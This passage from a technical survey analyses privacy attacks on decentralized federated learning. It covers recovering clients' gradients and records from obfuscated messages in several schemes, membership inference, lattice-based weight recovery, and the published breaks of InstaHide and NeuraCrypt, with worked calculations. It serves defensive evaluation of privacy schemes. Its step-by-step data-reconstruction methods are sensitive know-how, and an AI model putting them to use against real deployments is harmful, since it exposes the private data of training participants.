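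Dekker and colleagues treat each value that changes between sums as a new unknown, so the attack succeeds only if enough values stay the same. They generated random networks, excluding the trivial cases in which a colluder had only one honest neighbour. With three colluders and 15 honest neighbours, the colluders could recover at least one neighbour's value in 11.0% of the networks. When clients updated their values at random times, recovery took an average of 8.8 sums per colluder.

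Dekker and colleagues propose changing the network as a defence. They prove that if its shortest loop contains $2k$ clients, fewer than $k$ colluders cannot recover a value exactly. If the network has no loops, no number of colluders can.

El Mrini and colleagues recovered values from a line network, even though a line has no loops. One reason is that an attacker at the end of a line has only one honest neighbour, a case that Dekker and colleagues exclude. El Mrini and colleagues' attacker also knows the mixing weights and uses them to link the messages from every round, whereas the theorem assumes that the colluders learn nothing about how a client computes its new value from earlier ones. Removing loops from a network therefore isn't enough to protect clients from an attacker that knows how they average.

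An attacker that knows the network can also choose which clients to corrupt. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) considers an attacker that corrupts the best-placed clients first and sees the summed gradient of each connected group of honest clients that remains. It tested gradient inversion on groups of 1, 4 and 16 clients and found that the privacy loss depended on group size.

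### Membership inference in changing networks

Pasquini and colleagues mostly studied networks with fixed links. In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) let clients swap places in the network during training, so each client's model mixed with more of the others. Their attacker could see every client's model and used the best possible threshold for deciding whether a record was in the training set, so their results are close to a worst case for this type of attack.

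Most of the experiments had 150 clients with two neighbours each. The table shows the ranges across four datasets when performance on the shared task was at its best. Guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50%.

| Network | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed links | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Changing links | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

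Changing the links made the models more accurate and the attack less accurate, but the attack still worked far better than guessing. More neighbours also helped, and ten changing neighbours gave about the same results as 25 fixed ones. The attack became more accurate when clients held different kinds of data. If the clients' models overfitted their own data early in training, better mixing couldn't remove the membership leak, even when the models later generalised better.

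El Mrini and colleagues warn that a changing network may instead expose more clients, because more of them can become an attacker's direct neighbours. The two findings concern different attacks, so they don't conflict. Touat and colleagues' attacker judges each model separately, so mixing dilutes the evidence it looks for. El Mrini and colleagues' attacker combines messages to reverse the dilution, but in a changing network it must know every round's mixing matrix.

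### Recovering weights that the attacker doesn't know

*When Topology Betrays Privacy* describes an attack on secure sums that doesn't require knowing the honest clients' weights. The attack assumes that the weights are whole multiples of a known unit. It also relies on each client applying the same weights to every parameter of a model, so a model with thousands of parameters gives the attackers thousands of sums with the same few hidden weights.

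In an invented example, three colluders each average the models of the same two honest clients, whose values for one parameter are $p$ and $q$. After subtracting their own contributions and dividing by the unit, the colluders have $p+q$, $p+2q$ and $2p+q$, but they don't know these formulas.

1. They look for a combination of their three numbers that is zero for every parameter. Three times the first minus the second and third always works.
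2. Each honest client's three weights must satisfy the same rule, so three times its first weight equals the sum of its second and third.
3. If the colluders know that every weight is one or two units, only (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) fit.
4. With the weights known, they solve for the models. If the colluders' numbers are 12, 19 and 17, the honest clients hold 5 and 7.

The colluders can't tell which client holds which model, because swapping the models gives the same sums. In larger networks, they use lattice reduction, a code-breaking method that searches for short lists of whole numbers. It usually returns many false candidates along with the true weights, so the colluders discard any that contradict what they know about the network.

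| Clients and links | Share colluding | Trials in which the candidates included all the true weights | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, 20 links | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 clients, 20 links | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 clients, 20 links | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 clients, 40 links | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 clients, 40 links | 80% | 97% | 328 |

With the true weights, the attackers recovered the clients' gradients almost exactly and used those gradients to reconstruct images, shopping records and short messages. Even some false candidates led to recognisable images, since they can be partly right. In the main experiments, each client computed its gradient from a single example.

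The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest clients in each part of the network that it tries to solve. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting model. In later rounds, it recovers the clients' models after their local steps but not the steps themselves.

Rounding the numbers to eight decimal places didn't stop the attack if the colluders used enough parameters, but rounding to four did. Adding noise to each sum also prevented full recovery of the weights, although a more tolerant version of the attack still found a quarter to a half of the true ones. Noise that clients add to their own models before summing doesn't hide the weights, because each sum is still an exact combination of the noisy models. In that case, only the noise protects the data.

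Attackers may also be able to learn which clients are connected. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Models to Network Topologies*, propose an attack that infers the network's links from the clients' models. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) argue that attackers can use knowledge of the network to get at private data, and that protections for gradients and models overlook this. An attacker who knows the links knows which weights are zero, but not the values of the others.

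### The attacker must know every round's weights

The knowledge matrix attack depends most on the attacker knowing the mixing matrix of every round. El Mrini and colleagues consider this realistic because attackers can often look up the network and infer the weights. They add that even summary statistics can reveal links. For example, designers often publish the spectral gap, which determines how fast averaging converges, and in some networks a client can combine it with its own links to infer the other links.

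These arguments are strongest for fixed weights that follow a public rule. Private random weights are meant to keep the attacker from knowing the weights. In the three-client line, the attacker can work out from the 7 that client 3 holds 12 only because it knows that client 2's weights are all 1/3. If client 2 had secretly given weights of 1/2 to the attacker's 3, 1/4 to its own 6 and 1/4 to client 3's value, the same 7 would mean client 3 held 16. With weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, client 3 would hold 9.

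Wang and Poor's scheme hides less of the matrix than this, because the weights on the models can be public. But the secret shares and step sizes change every round, so even if a client's gradient stays constant, the attacker doesn't know its coefficients and can't construct the knowledge matrix.

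## How much the obfuscated messages still reveal

An attacker who doesn't know a client's secret weights still knows the rules they follow, because the protocol is public. In Wang and Poor's scheme, for example, the step sizes are positive, their average can be public, and each client's random shares add up to one. If the model has many parameters, an attacker can use these rules to remove most of the obfuscation.

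Results below without a named source were calculated for this reference from the published equations. They show what the messages contain, not whether an attack on a real system would succeed.

### One number and one secret factor

In the simplest case, treated in Wang and Poor's privacy theorem, the adversary sees the product $\lambda g$ of one gradient entry $g$, uniform between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and one secret step size $\lambda$, uniform between 0 and $2\bar\lambda$. The remaining entropy of $g$, $\ln\kappa - \gamma$, sets only a lower limit on the adversary's error, so it doesn't show how close the adversary can get.

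It always learns the sign, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change it. It also learns a minimum size, because $\lambda$ can't exceed $2\bar\lambda$. Let $r$ be the size of the product as a fraction of the largest possible product, $2\bar\lambda\kappa$. The size of $g$ then lies between $r\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and the best estimate of it is

$$\kappa\,\frac{1-r}{\ln(1/r)}$$

If $\kappa = 5$ and step sizes go up to 1, a product of 2 means that $g$ is between 2 and 5, and the best guess is 3.27. Averaged over all possible products, the squared error of this estimate is

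$$\kappa^2\left(\tfrac13 - \ln\tfrac43\right)$$

For $\kappa = 5$ this mean squared error is 1.14, compared with 8.33 for an adversary that sees nothing and 2.08 for one that learns only the sign. Seeing the product therefore reduces the typical error from 2.9 to 1.1. Wang and Poor's lower bound of 0.46 is correct, but no adversary can reach it. The product reveals $\ln 2 + \gamma$ nats of information, or 1.83 bits. One bit is the sign, and the other 0.83 bits concern the size.

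If an adversary sees a product of zero, the gradient is nearly always zero, because a uniformly drawn step size is almost never exactly zero. Wang and Poor add that the adversary can't be sure, since the step size might be zero instead. They also argue that when step sizes shrink to zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient, but this is true only when they reach exactly zero. While the mean step size is positive, the adversary loses no information unless the product is so small that rounding erases it when the client adds it to a much larger model parameter.

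### A long gradient keeps its direction

Wang and Poor extend their result to longer gradients by treating each entry separately, since each has its own random step size. This leaves out what the entries reveal together. If many entries contribute to the gradient's length, the random errors largely average out, and the cosine of the angle between the scaled gradient $\Lambda g$ and the true one is close to

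$$\frac{\bar\lambda}{\sqrt{\bar\lambda^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the step sizes. For step sizes uniform between 0 and $2\bar\lambda$, the variance is $\bar\lambda^2/3$ and the cosine is $\sqrt3/2$, or 0.87. The obfuscation turns the gradient by 30 degrees, however small the steps are. Two unrelated lists with as many entries as Wang and Poor's network has parameters would have a cosine of around 0.001.

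The step sizes in their experiment vary much less, so they turn the gradient less.

| Iteration | Step size as a share of the largest possible | Cosine with the true gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 10 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9995 | 1.7° |
| 100 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.999996 | 0.2° |

Published tests of other defences suggest that a gradient that is 30 degrees off is still useful to an attacker. At that angle, the random part of the message has a third of the gradient's power, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.8 decibels. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, added noise as strong as the gradient (0 decibels) and still recovered most of the structure of the clients' images. The comparison is only approximate because their noise was independent of the gradient, whereas random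 factors disturb large entries more than small ones.

Yue and colleagues also ran a more directly relevant test, in which clients sent only the sign of each entry in their updates, after five local epochs on batches of 16 ImageNet pictures. The attack searched over shrunken pictures with a sixteenth as many numbers, and then a neural network trained on public images sharpened the results. Yue and colleagues could make out the main objects and the layout of the background, though they assumed that the attacker already knew the labels. Multiplying by positive step sizes leaves every sign unchanged, so an attacker that has isolated $\Lambda g$ could keep only the signs of its entries and use the same method.

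The signs can also reveal a single record's label, because the negative bias gradient that marks the correct class stays negative when multiplied by any positive factor.

### Two messages cancel the model

In the actual scheme, an adversary receives $v_{ij}$, which is the weighted model $w_{ij}x_j$ minus a share $b_{ij}$ of the step, rather than $\Lambda g$ alone. The model is much larger than the step and seems to hide it.

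Suppose an eavesdropper, or two colluding neighbours, obtain the messages that client $j$ sends to clients 1 and 3 in the same round. The mixing weights are public, so they can divide each message by its weight and subtract:

$$\frac{v_{1j}}{w_{1j}} - \frac{v_{3j}}{w_{3j}} = -\left(\frac{b_{1j}}{w_{1j}} - \frac{b_{3j}}{w_{3j}}\right)\Lambda_j g_j$$

The model has gone. What remains is the step times one unknown number, which may be negative.

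For example, suppose client 2 in the three-client line holds a model with two parameters, (12, 6), a step of (1, −2) and weights of 1/3. It gives client 1 a 0.5 share of the step and client 3 a 0.2 share, so it sends them (3.5, 3) and (3.8, 2.4). Dividing both messages by 1/3 and subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.9, 1.8), which is −0.9 times the step. The attacker now has the step's direction up to sign, and cosine matching needs only the direction. To find the sign, the attacker can try both or check which one leaves a single negative bias gradient in the last layer.

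Keeping the mixing weights secret as well would help only a little if a single weight multiplies the whole model. The attacker could subtract the multiple of the second message that leaves the smallest remainder. That remainder is proportional to the step minus its overlap with the second message, and the overlap is small if the step and the model point in unrelated directions.

### The next round reveals the scale

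An eavesdropper on all of a client's links can also find the unknown number. Within one round, the share that the client keeps for itself prevents this. Over two rounds, the rule that the shares sum to one gives a balance equation:

$$x_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + \text{received} - \text{sent} - \Lambda_j^t g_j^t$$

The eavesdropper knows what the client received and sent, and the direction of the step. It also knows that the current model equals one message divided by its weight, plus some multiple of that direction, so the next model must lie on a line that the eavesdropper can calculate. The next round's messages give a second line through that model, in the direction of the next step, and the model's true value is the point where the two lines cross.

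In the example, suppose client 2 receives messages that add up to (2, 1). Three times its message to client 1, plus what it received, minus what it sent, is (5.2, 4.6). Client 2's next model is on the line through that point in the direction (1, −2). In the next round, client 2 sends (1.7, 1.1) to client 1 and (0.7, 0.6) to client 3. These messages show that the same model is also on the line through (5.1, 3.3) in the direction (2, 1). The lines cross at (5.7, 3.6), which is exactly the model client 2 holds. After a third round, the eavesdropper has two consecutive models, and the balance equation gives the step between them, including its size.

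The random shares therefore add no lasting protection against an eavesdropper who monitors every link if the client has at least two neighbours and the model has at least two parameters. The random step sizes in $\Lambda$ are then the only remaining protection. Wang and Poor claim that protection against this eavesdropper is their main advantage over earlier schemes.

### Many entries carry the same data

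Random step sizes would protect each entry well if the entries were unrelated, but in a neural network they are related. For example, a fully connected first layer that takes 784-pixel images and has 200 units has 156,800 weights, but for one record their gradients depend on only 984 numbers: the 784 pixel values and the 200 units' errors.

An attacker can exploit this by averaging. If the units' errors are all the same size, each of the 200 entries for a pixel is the pixel's value times the error times a separate random step size. The attacker uses the signs of the bias gradients to decide which entries to negate so that they don't cancel. The average of 200 uniform factors has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{3 \times 200}$, or 4.1%. Dividing by the average bias gradient, which also has an error of 4.1%, recovers the pixel with an error of about 6%. The error in the average bias gradient is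 the same for every pixel, so it only makes the picture slightly too bright or too dark.

Using the largest entry for each pixel instead of the average reduces the error to less than 1%, because a uniform factor can't exceed $2\bar\lambda$ and the largest of 200 draws typically falls only about 0.5% short of that limit.

If a few units have much larger errors than the rest, the average effectively uses fewer entries. Averaging over the equivalent of 20 equal units recovers each pixel to within about 18%. An attacker could do better by estimating each unit's error from its row of 784 entries and weighting the rows accordingly.

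This is why the theorem for one number doesn't carry over. It assumes that the attacker's only evidence about an entry is that entry's own product. In a layer with equal errors and equally bright pixels, the attacker can combine the averages for the entry's row and column. The squared error of the attacker's estimate would then be about 0.05 for an entry as large as 5, and even less for smaller entries, whereas the theorem's lower bound on the average squared error is 0.46.

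Wang and Poor's network begins with convolutional layers, so this method wouldn't return the pixels directly. But its 1,676,266 parameters match a design in which the layer of 512 units takes 3,136 inputs and contains 96% of the model. For a single record, averaging over 512 equal units would recover those inputs with an error of about 4%, even with the theorem's wide range of step sizes. The attacker would still have to reconstruct the image from those inputs.

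Multiplying every entry in a message by the same random factor preserves the exact ratios between entries. Using a separate factor for each entry avoids this, but an observer can average the factors out wherever entries repeat the same information.

### Gradients that persist

Averaging also works over time. If a client's gradient stays the same for $T$ rounds while the client draws new step sizes, the average of the $T$ products has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{3T}$. The largest product is again more accurate, with an error of roughly $1/T$.

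| Rounds with the same gradient | Error of the average | Error using the largest product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

An attacker that has only used the two-message subtraction doesn't know the scale or sign of each round's result. It can rescale the results to the same length and match their signs by comparing rounds. Two scaled versions of the same gradient have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other, or about −0.75 if their signs differ.

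A client's gradient is most likely to persist from one round to the next near convergence. The overall gradient is then close to zero, but a single client's gradient usually isn't, because its data differ from everyone else's. If each client computes its gradient from all its records, it sends nearly the same information every round.

Work on other schemes confirms that this stage is dangerous. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) considers a server that sees only the sum of the participating clients' models, with different clients taking part in each round. If the individual models barely change between rounds, the server can recover each one by comparing sums. For example, if three clients' values add up to 21 in one round and two of the same clients' values add up to 15 in the next, the third client's value is 6. A malicious server can keep the models nearly unchanged by sending out the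 same global model in consecutive rounds. The paper proposes a guarantee that, across all rounds, the server can learn at best the sum of a chosen number of clients' models. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists leakage accumulated over several rounds among the ways gradient inversion has grown beyond single records.

Convergence can also reveal a client's gradient. *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Optimization via Decomposition* (2018) proves that a curious neighbour can't infer the gradient at any point except the optimum. At the optimum, the optimality conditions give the neighbour an extra equation. If the neighbour is also connected to all the client's other neighbours, it can then calculate the client's gradient at that point exactly.

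For a similar reason, neighbours can recover a client's final gradient in Gao and colleagues' scheme if they all collude. However the client splits its tracking list, the pieces must add up to the whole, so the list always equals the client's current gradient plus everything it has received minus everything it has sent. At convergence the list is zero, so the client's gradient at the optimum equals the total sent minus the total received. Colluding neighbours, or a single neighbour if the client has only one, can calculate this from the messages in both directions. Drawing the random weights from a wider range doesn't prevent this, because the weights cancel out in the sum.

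### FLUE's secret weights

Atallah's FLUE has a different weakness, because what it keeps secret is a short list of weights that apply to the whole model. In the version without surpluses that Atallah used for neural networks, client $i$'s message in a descent step is

$$p_i = \gamma_j\, x_i^{(j)} - \eta\, B_{ji}\, g_i$$

or the scaled model copy minus the coded gradient. Atallah advises against coefficients of 1 in the encoding matrix $B$, because they would leave a gradient uncoded. But $B$ is public, so an observer can divide by 3 as easily as by 1.

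If all clients start from the same known model, anyone who knows the shared scaling weight $\gamma_j$ can calculate the first gradient exactly. With MNIST, the server can work out $\gamma_j$ without being told. The images have black corners, and first-layer weights attached to a black pixel have a gradient of zero, so dividing the message by the starting model at those weights gives exactly $\gamma_j$.

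The second cycle is no safer than the first. Each client adds its private mixture of old copies to the server's broadcast, but all the old copies still equal the starting model. Their weights add up to $1-\gamma_j$, so every client's mixture is the same, whichever private weights it chose. The private weights first make a difference in the third cycle.

The obfuscated messages may still not hide much. Atallah's version for neural networks uses the same private weights in the descent and ascent halves of a cycle. Both copies therefore contain the same secret mixture, and the difference between them equals the difference between two public broadcasts. Subtracting the descent message from the ascent message removes the mixture.

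Suppose a client's secret mixture is 4 and the two broadcasts are 5 and 5.4, so its copies are 9 and 9.4. Its gradients at those copies are 2 and 2.2, $\gamma_j$ is 1/2, and $\eta B_{ji}$ is 0.3. In the next cycle the client sends 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 and 4.7 + 0.66 = 5.36, which differ by 1.46. Subtracting half the gap between the broadcasts, 0.2, leaves 1.26, and dividing that by 0.3 gives 4.2, the sum of the two gradients. An observer can calculate this without knowing the secret mixture. If the client used different records in the two halves, the result is the combined gradient of both batches, and with several local epochs it is a total over several steps.

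Atallah considers FLUE most secure when clients draw new weights for every half-cycle, which prevents this subtraction. Even then, all of a client's model copies are combinations of the starting model and the server's broadcasts, and the client's own gradient enters them only through the server's averages. With three descent and three ascent steps per cycle, the server has sent 60 broadcasts after ten cycles. The secret part of any message is then some combination of 61 lists of numbers the server already has (the starting model and the 60 broadcasts), while the message has 199,210 entries.

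The server can find the combination of the 61 lists that best fits the message and subtract it, leaving the coded gradient minus its overlap with the lists. A gradient in an unrelated direction would lose about 0.03% of its squared length. Real gradients would lose more, possibly much more, because the broadcasts contain earlier gradients that may resemble the current one. FLUE's secret weights mainly protect this overlap in later rounds.

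Surpluses don't change this conclusion, because the client builds them from the same copies and broadcasts. Using different surplus matrices in the two halves of a cycle would disturb the simple subtraction, but the surpluses would stay within the same set of combinations, even if $\varepsilon$ were much larger than the convergence proof allows.

### What designers can change

Gradients change during training, especially if a client uses new random records in each round. Averaging over rounds then gives the mean gradient of all the client's data, which reveals less about any one record. This doesn't protect against the calculations that use the direction of a gradient, the difference between two messages or the averages within a layer, because each needs only one round.

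Large batches help more. With $N$ records, the gradient of a layer with $m$ units and $d$ inputs depends on about $N(m+d)$ numbers instead of $m+d$, so there is less repetition to exploit. A rough count puts the relative error that remains after the best averaging at

$$\sqrt{\frac{N(m+d)}{3md}}$$

For the layer with 200 units, the error in the batch's gradient is 5% for one record, 18% for 16 and 37% for 64, compared with 58% if the entries were unrelated. The attacker still has to separate the records. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks depend on strong assumptions and become much weaker without them. They also found that the right combination of defences weakened attacks even when those assumptions held.

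Attacks on large batches have since improved. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker fully controlled the network's parameters, whereas their attack can recover far more from ImageNet by observation alone. Random step sizes that vary by 58% would spoil both the exact ratios that their attack uses and its check on each recovered record. However, the step sizes in Wang and Poor's experiment vary by only 3% at the tenth iteration and 0.3% at the hundredth, which may or may not be enough to stop the attack.

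Taking several local steps per round makes ordinary gradient inversion harder, but it can weaken this kind of obfuscation. If a client draws new step sizes for each of five local steps and the gradients are similar, the randomness partly averages out before the client sends anything. The cosine similarity between the client's message and the true gradient then rises from 0.87 to 0.97.

A client could also draw its step sizes from a wider distribution. If they are positive with a standard deviation ten times their mean, the cosine falls to 0.1. But this would loosen Wang and Poor's convergence bounds, which contain the sum of the squared mean and the variance. That sum would be 76 times as large as for uniform step sizes. The signs would still be visible, and an attacker could average logarithms, which a few extreme values affect much less. For a lognormal distribution of this width and 200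 equal units, this would recover the pixels to about 15%, apart from overall brightness.

The strongest version of this reply is Gao and colleagues' design, which lets the random factors be negative. In the first round, a client sends its starting model and its gradient at that model, with each gradient entry multiplied by a separate random step size. If the step sizes come from a normal distribution centred on zero, their signs are random, so the cosine is close to zero and the earlier averages reveal nothing.

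But averages of squares do reveal the pixels, because squaring removes the signs. The mean of 200 squared normal factors is accurate to 10%, so the attacker can estimate each pixel to about 5%, again apart from overall brightness. This requires one record, equal errors in all 200 units, and step sizes from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues' proof that other gradients could have produced the same messages remains valid, but in a layer like this, those gradients would need an extremely unlikely set of step sizes. Their convergence proof covers only convex problems, many of which have far less repetition than a neural network's first layer.

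An attacker can also train a network to undo the random factors instead of working out such formulas by hand. It knows how clients draw the factors, so it can create training data by applying factors of its own to the gradients of public records. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a model trained on auxiliary data in this way to break other defences for both images and text.

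### What the secret weights do hide

Some protection remains despite these calculations, most clearly when the model has a single parameter, such as an estimate of one temperature. Subtracting two messages then gives the step multiplied by an unknown number, which could be anything. The two lines in the second calculation become the same line, so they have no single crossing point. The gradient has only one entry, so it contains no repetition. Much of the theory of random-weight schemes comes from problems with few parameters, and the schemes protect those better than they protect neural networks.

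A single curious neighbour also learns much less than an eavesdropper. It receives only one message per round from each client, so it has no second message to cancel the model. It could guess that the sender's model is close to its own and subtract that, but the gap between two neighbours' models is often about as large as a step, so the result would mix the gap with the step. If all clients start from the same model, there is no such gap in the first round, and subtraction would expose the step. Random weights therefore still help protect clients that encrypt their links and have at least one neighbour outside any collusion, although part of that protection comes from the encryption.

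Random step sizes protect distant clients too. In the earlier attack on the three-client line, any error in the estimate of client 2's step tripled in the estimate of client 3's. If client 2's second step of 6 had a random factor with a standard deviation of 58%, client 1's estimate of that step would be off by about 3.5, and its estimate of client 3's step by about 10. Errors would grow further with each additional link. An eavesdropper on every link avoids this buildup of error because it can read the distant client's own messages.

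## Whether a failed attack shows that a scheme protects data

The attack that Wang and Poor ran on their scheme recovered no recognisable image, but it was designed for ordinary gradients, so it might have failed even if the messages leak. A successful attack proves a leak, but how much a failed one tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed against a leaky scheme. For example, if an attack would break 90% of leaky schemes, its failure multiplies the odds that a scheme is sound by ten, while the failure of an attack that would break only 10% multiplies them by about 1.1.

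### What an adaptive attack changes

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random values that clients draw, and designs the attack around it. One thing to change is the matching function, which scores how well a guessed record explains the message. When clients send only the sign of each gradient entry, Yue and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert \tanh(g(u')) - \mathrm{sign}(g)\rVert^2$$

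where $g(u')$ is the gradient of the guess. The function tanh squashes every number to between −1 and 1, so the attacker compares signs with near-signs. This was the attack that recovered the main objects in the pictures from signs alone.

An attacker can also estimate a defence's unknown settings from the messages. In *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the clipping limit from the length of each layer's gradient, and the pruning rate from the share of zeros. They apply the same transformation to each guess before comparing it with the message, and search only among images that a generator trained on public pictures can produce. The table shows the quality of reconstructed 32 × 32 faces as PSNR, where higher is better.

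| Defence | Euclidean matching | Cosine matching | Adaptive attack with generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| Clipping | 6.8 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Dropping 90% of entries | 4.8 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Soteria (prunes the features in one layer) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The clipping row is the most relevant to random weights. Clipping changes only a gradient's length, so it seems to protect the face from Euclidean matching but gives almost no protection against cosine matching. Wang and Poor tested their scheme against Euclidean matching.

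The other rows are harder to interpret. The adaptive attack recovered hair colour, skin colour and head posture but not the exact face, and each gradient came from a single image on an untrained network. A generator trained on faces also produces a plausible face whatever the message contains, so some of the improvement may come from the generator rather than the gradient.

Nobody appears to have published a matching function for random step sizes, but the rules of Wang and Poor's scheme suggest one. Suppose the attacker has isolated the products $d_k = \lambda_k g_k$, with every step size uniform between 0 and $2\bar\lambda$. The most likely guess then minimises

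$$\sum_k \ln |g_k(u')| \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \frac{d_k}{g_k(u')} \le 2\bar\lambda$$

The most likely guess has the smallest gradient that is still large enough to produce every product. Suppose the largest step size is 1 and the products are (2, −3). Guesses with gradients (2.5, −4) and (1.5, −4) are equally far from the products, so Euclidean matching ranks them equally. But the second is impossible, because it would need a step size of 1.33. A guess with gradient (5, −9) is possible but 4.5 times less likely than the first.

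The attacker can combine rounds in the same way. Averaging messages works only while the gradient stays nearly constant. But a client's records stay the same even when its gradient changes, so an attacker that knows the model in each round can look for one set of records that fits all the messages, adding up the scores across rounds. This attack is calculated from the published rules and has not been tested, and the hard limits on step sizes may make the search difficult.

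### Rotated records

Data miners tried secret linear transformations long before federated learning. If an organisation treats each record as a point in space and rotates all the points by the same secret amount, the distances between them don't change. Clustering gives the same result on the rotated data, so rotation also seemed to offer privacy with no loss of accuracy.

Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, gave the attacker some side information. If records have $n$ attributes and the attacker knows $n$ linearly independent originals along with their rotated versions, it can calculate the rotation and undo it for everyone. With fewer known records, it picks at random among the rotations that fit. The chance that its estimate of another record $x$ is within a relative error $\epsilon$ is

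$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert x\rVert}{2d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest combination of known records. If $d$ is a tenth of the record's length, the attacker gets within 10% one time in three. (The geometry makes this formula exact when two dimensions remain unknown. With more, close estimates are rarer than it predicts. This is a check of the formula, not a published correction.)

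The other attacker knows none of the originals but has a separate sample from the same population. Data usually spread out more in some directions than in others, and a rotation turns those directions along with the data. The attacker finds the main directions in both the sample and the rotated data, then lines them up. Each of the $n$ directions could still point either way, so the attacker tries all $2^n$ combinations and keeps the one that makes the rotated sample look most like the released data. With 1,000 artificial points and a sample of 50, the recovered points nearly coincided with the originals. The attack also worked well on three attributes of US census records with a 5% sample.

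The attack fails if the data spread equally in every direction. The number of combinations also doubles with each attribute, so in this form the attack wouldn't scale to a model with thousands of parameters. *Random Projection-based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, by Liu, Kargupta and Ryan, studies random projections, which can also reduce the number of attributes. Independent component analysis, the method behind the cocktail party attack, threatens both rotations and projections when the attacker has prior knowledge.

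### InstaHide and NeuraCrypt

InstaHide comes closer to random mixing weights because it draws new secrets for each encoding. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that sum to one, then flips the sign of each pixel at random. Its designers argued that the work needed to break it would grow exponentially with the number of images in a blend. They released a challenge of 5,000 encodings, each blending six images, in which each of 100 private images appeared about 100 times.

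Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in under an hour:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the random sign flips.
2. They trained a neural network on encodings of their own to recognise when two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others at once reached 96%.
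3. They used these scores to group the encodings by private image.
4. They read the private images' weights off the labels, which InstaHide mixes in the same proportions.
5. They solved for the private images by treating the public ones as noise.

The recovered images looked almost identical to the originals. Blending more images, which the designers expected to improve security, made the attack work better, because a blend of many public images behaves more like simple noise. In a variant with four images per blend, an attacker who knew the public images could work from a single encoding. In 69% of cases, the attacker identified all three public images and subtracted them.

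The team also recovered the true images by predicting the output of the random number generator in InstaHide's code. Random mixing weights would have the same weakness if a client drew them from a generator designed for simulation rather than cryptography.

NeuraCrypt was meant to let hospitals publish encoded chest X-rays for others to train on. It passes patches of each image through a secret random network and shuffles the outputs. *NeuraCrypt* (2021) concedes that its designers' own failed attacks were "not sufficient to prove the privacy" of the method. The designers also released a public challenge, in which the attacker gets a set of images and their encodings in a different order and has to match each image to its encoding.

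About two months later, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 X-rays correctly in under six hours on one machine. They created random encoders of their own and trained a network to recognise whether a patch and an encoded patch belong together. The network was right only 80% of the time, but combining patches raised its accuracy to over 95% for whole images. This still matched only a small share of the images correctly, because each encoding has thousands of wrong candidates. The researchers used those matches to work out the order of the patches, used the order to improve the matches, and repeated these steps until they had solved the challenge.

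The matched pairs also reveal the secret network. Each pair gives about half a million known outputs, so 60 pairs are enough to determine the network's roughly 30 million parameters. The result shows that an attacker can turn a tiny statistical advantage into a complete break. It doesn't show that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown X-ray, because the attacker in this challenge already has the images.

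### How far the comparison goes

| Scheme | What it encodes | How often the secrets change | What the attacker had, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Records | Never | All rotated records, and some originals or a similar sample |
| InstaHide | Images | With every encoding | About 100 encodings of each image |
| NeuraCrypt | Images | Never, except the patch order | All encodings and the originals |
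| Secret matrices (Hayati and colleagues) | Models | The matrices never do, but the random numbers do in every round | Encoded models from every round |
| Random step sizes and shares (Wang and Poor) | Gradients, combined with the model | In every round | Messages from every round, and the public mixing weights |

Rotations and NeuraCrypt are most like the schemes of Hayati and colleagues, whose secret matrices stay fixed. Anyone who learns enough pairs of original and encoded values can solve for a fixed secret. The danger is greater in Hayati and colleagues' schemes because clients need the matrices.

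InstaHide is the better comparison for Wang and Poor's scheme. It used new secrets for each encoding but reused the images, and the attackers combined encodings that shared an image. A client that trains on the same records in every round gives an attacker similar material. The attackers also took absolute values to remove InstaHide's random signs, and squaring does the same in Gao and colleagues' scheme.

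InstaHide's encodings have to be useful by themselves, because someone trains a model on them, but a client's message in federated learning only has to be useful in combination with others. Carlini, Deng and colleagues prove that any encoding that is useful by itself lets an observer distinguish some pairs of datasets better than by guessing, even if they differ in only one record. This doesn't apply to masks that cancel when added with wraparound, which make each client's message pure noise but leave the total exact. The theorems therefore don't rule out a secure form of random mixing.

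Gradients also depend on a model that changes every round, whereas InstaHide's images were fixed. But the changing model helps the client less if the attacker can work out the model, as an eavesdropper on every link can in Wang and Poor's scheme.

### Average records, weak attacks and weak baselines

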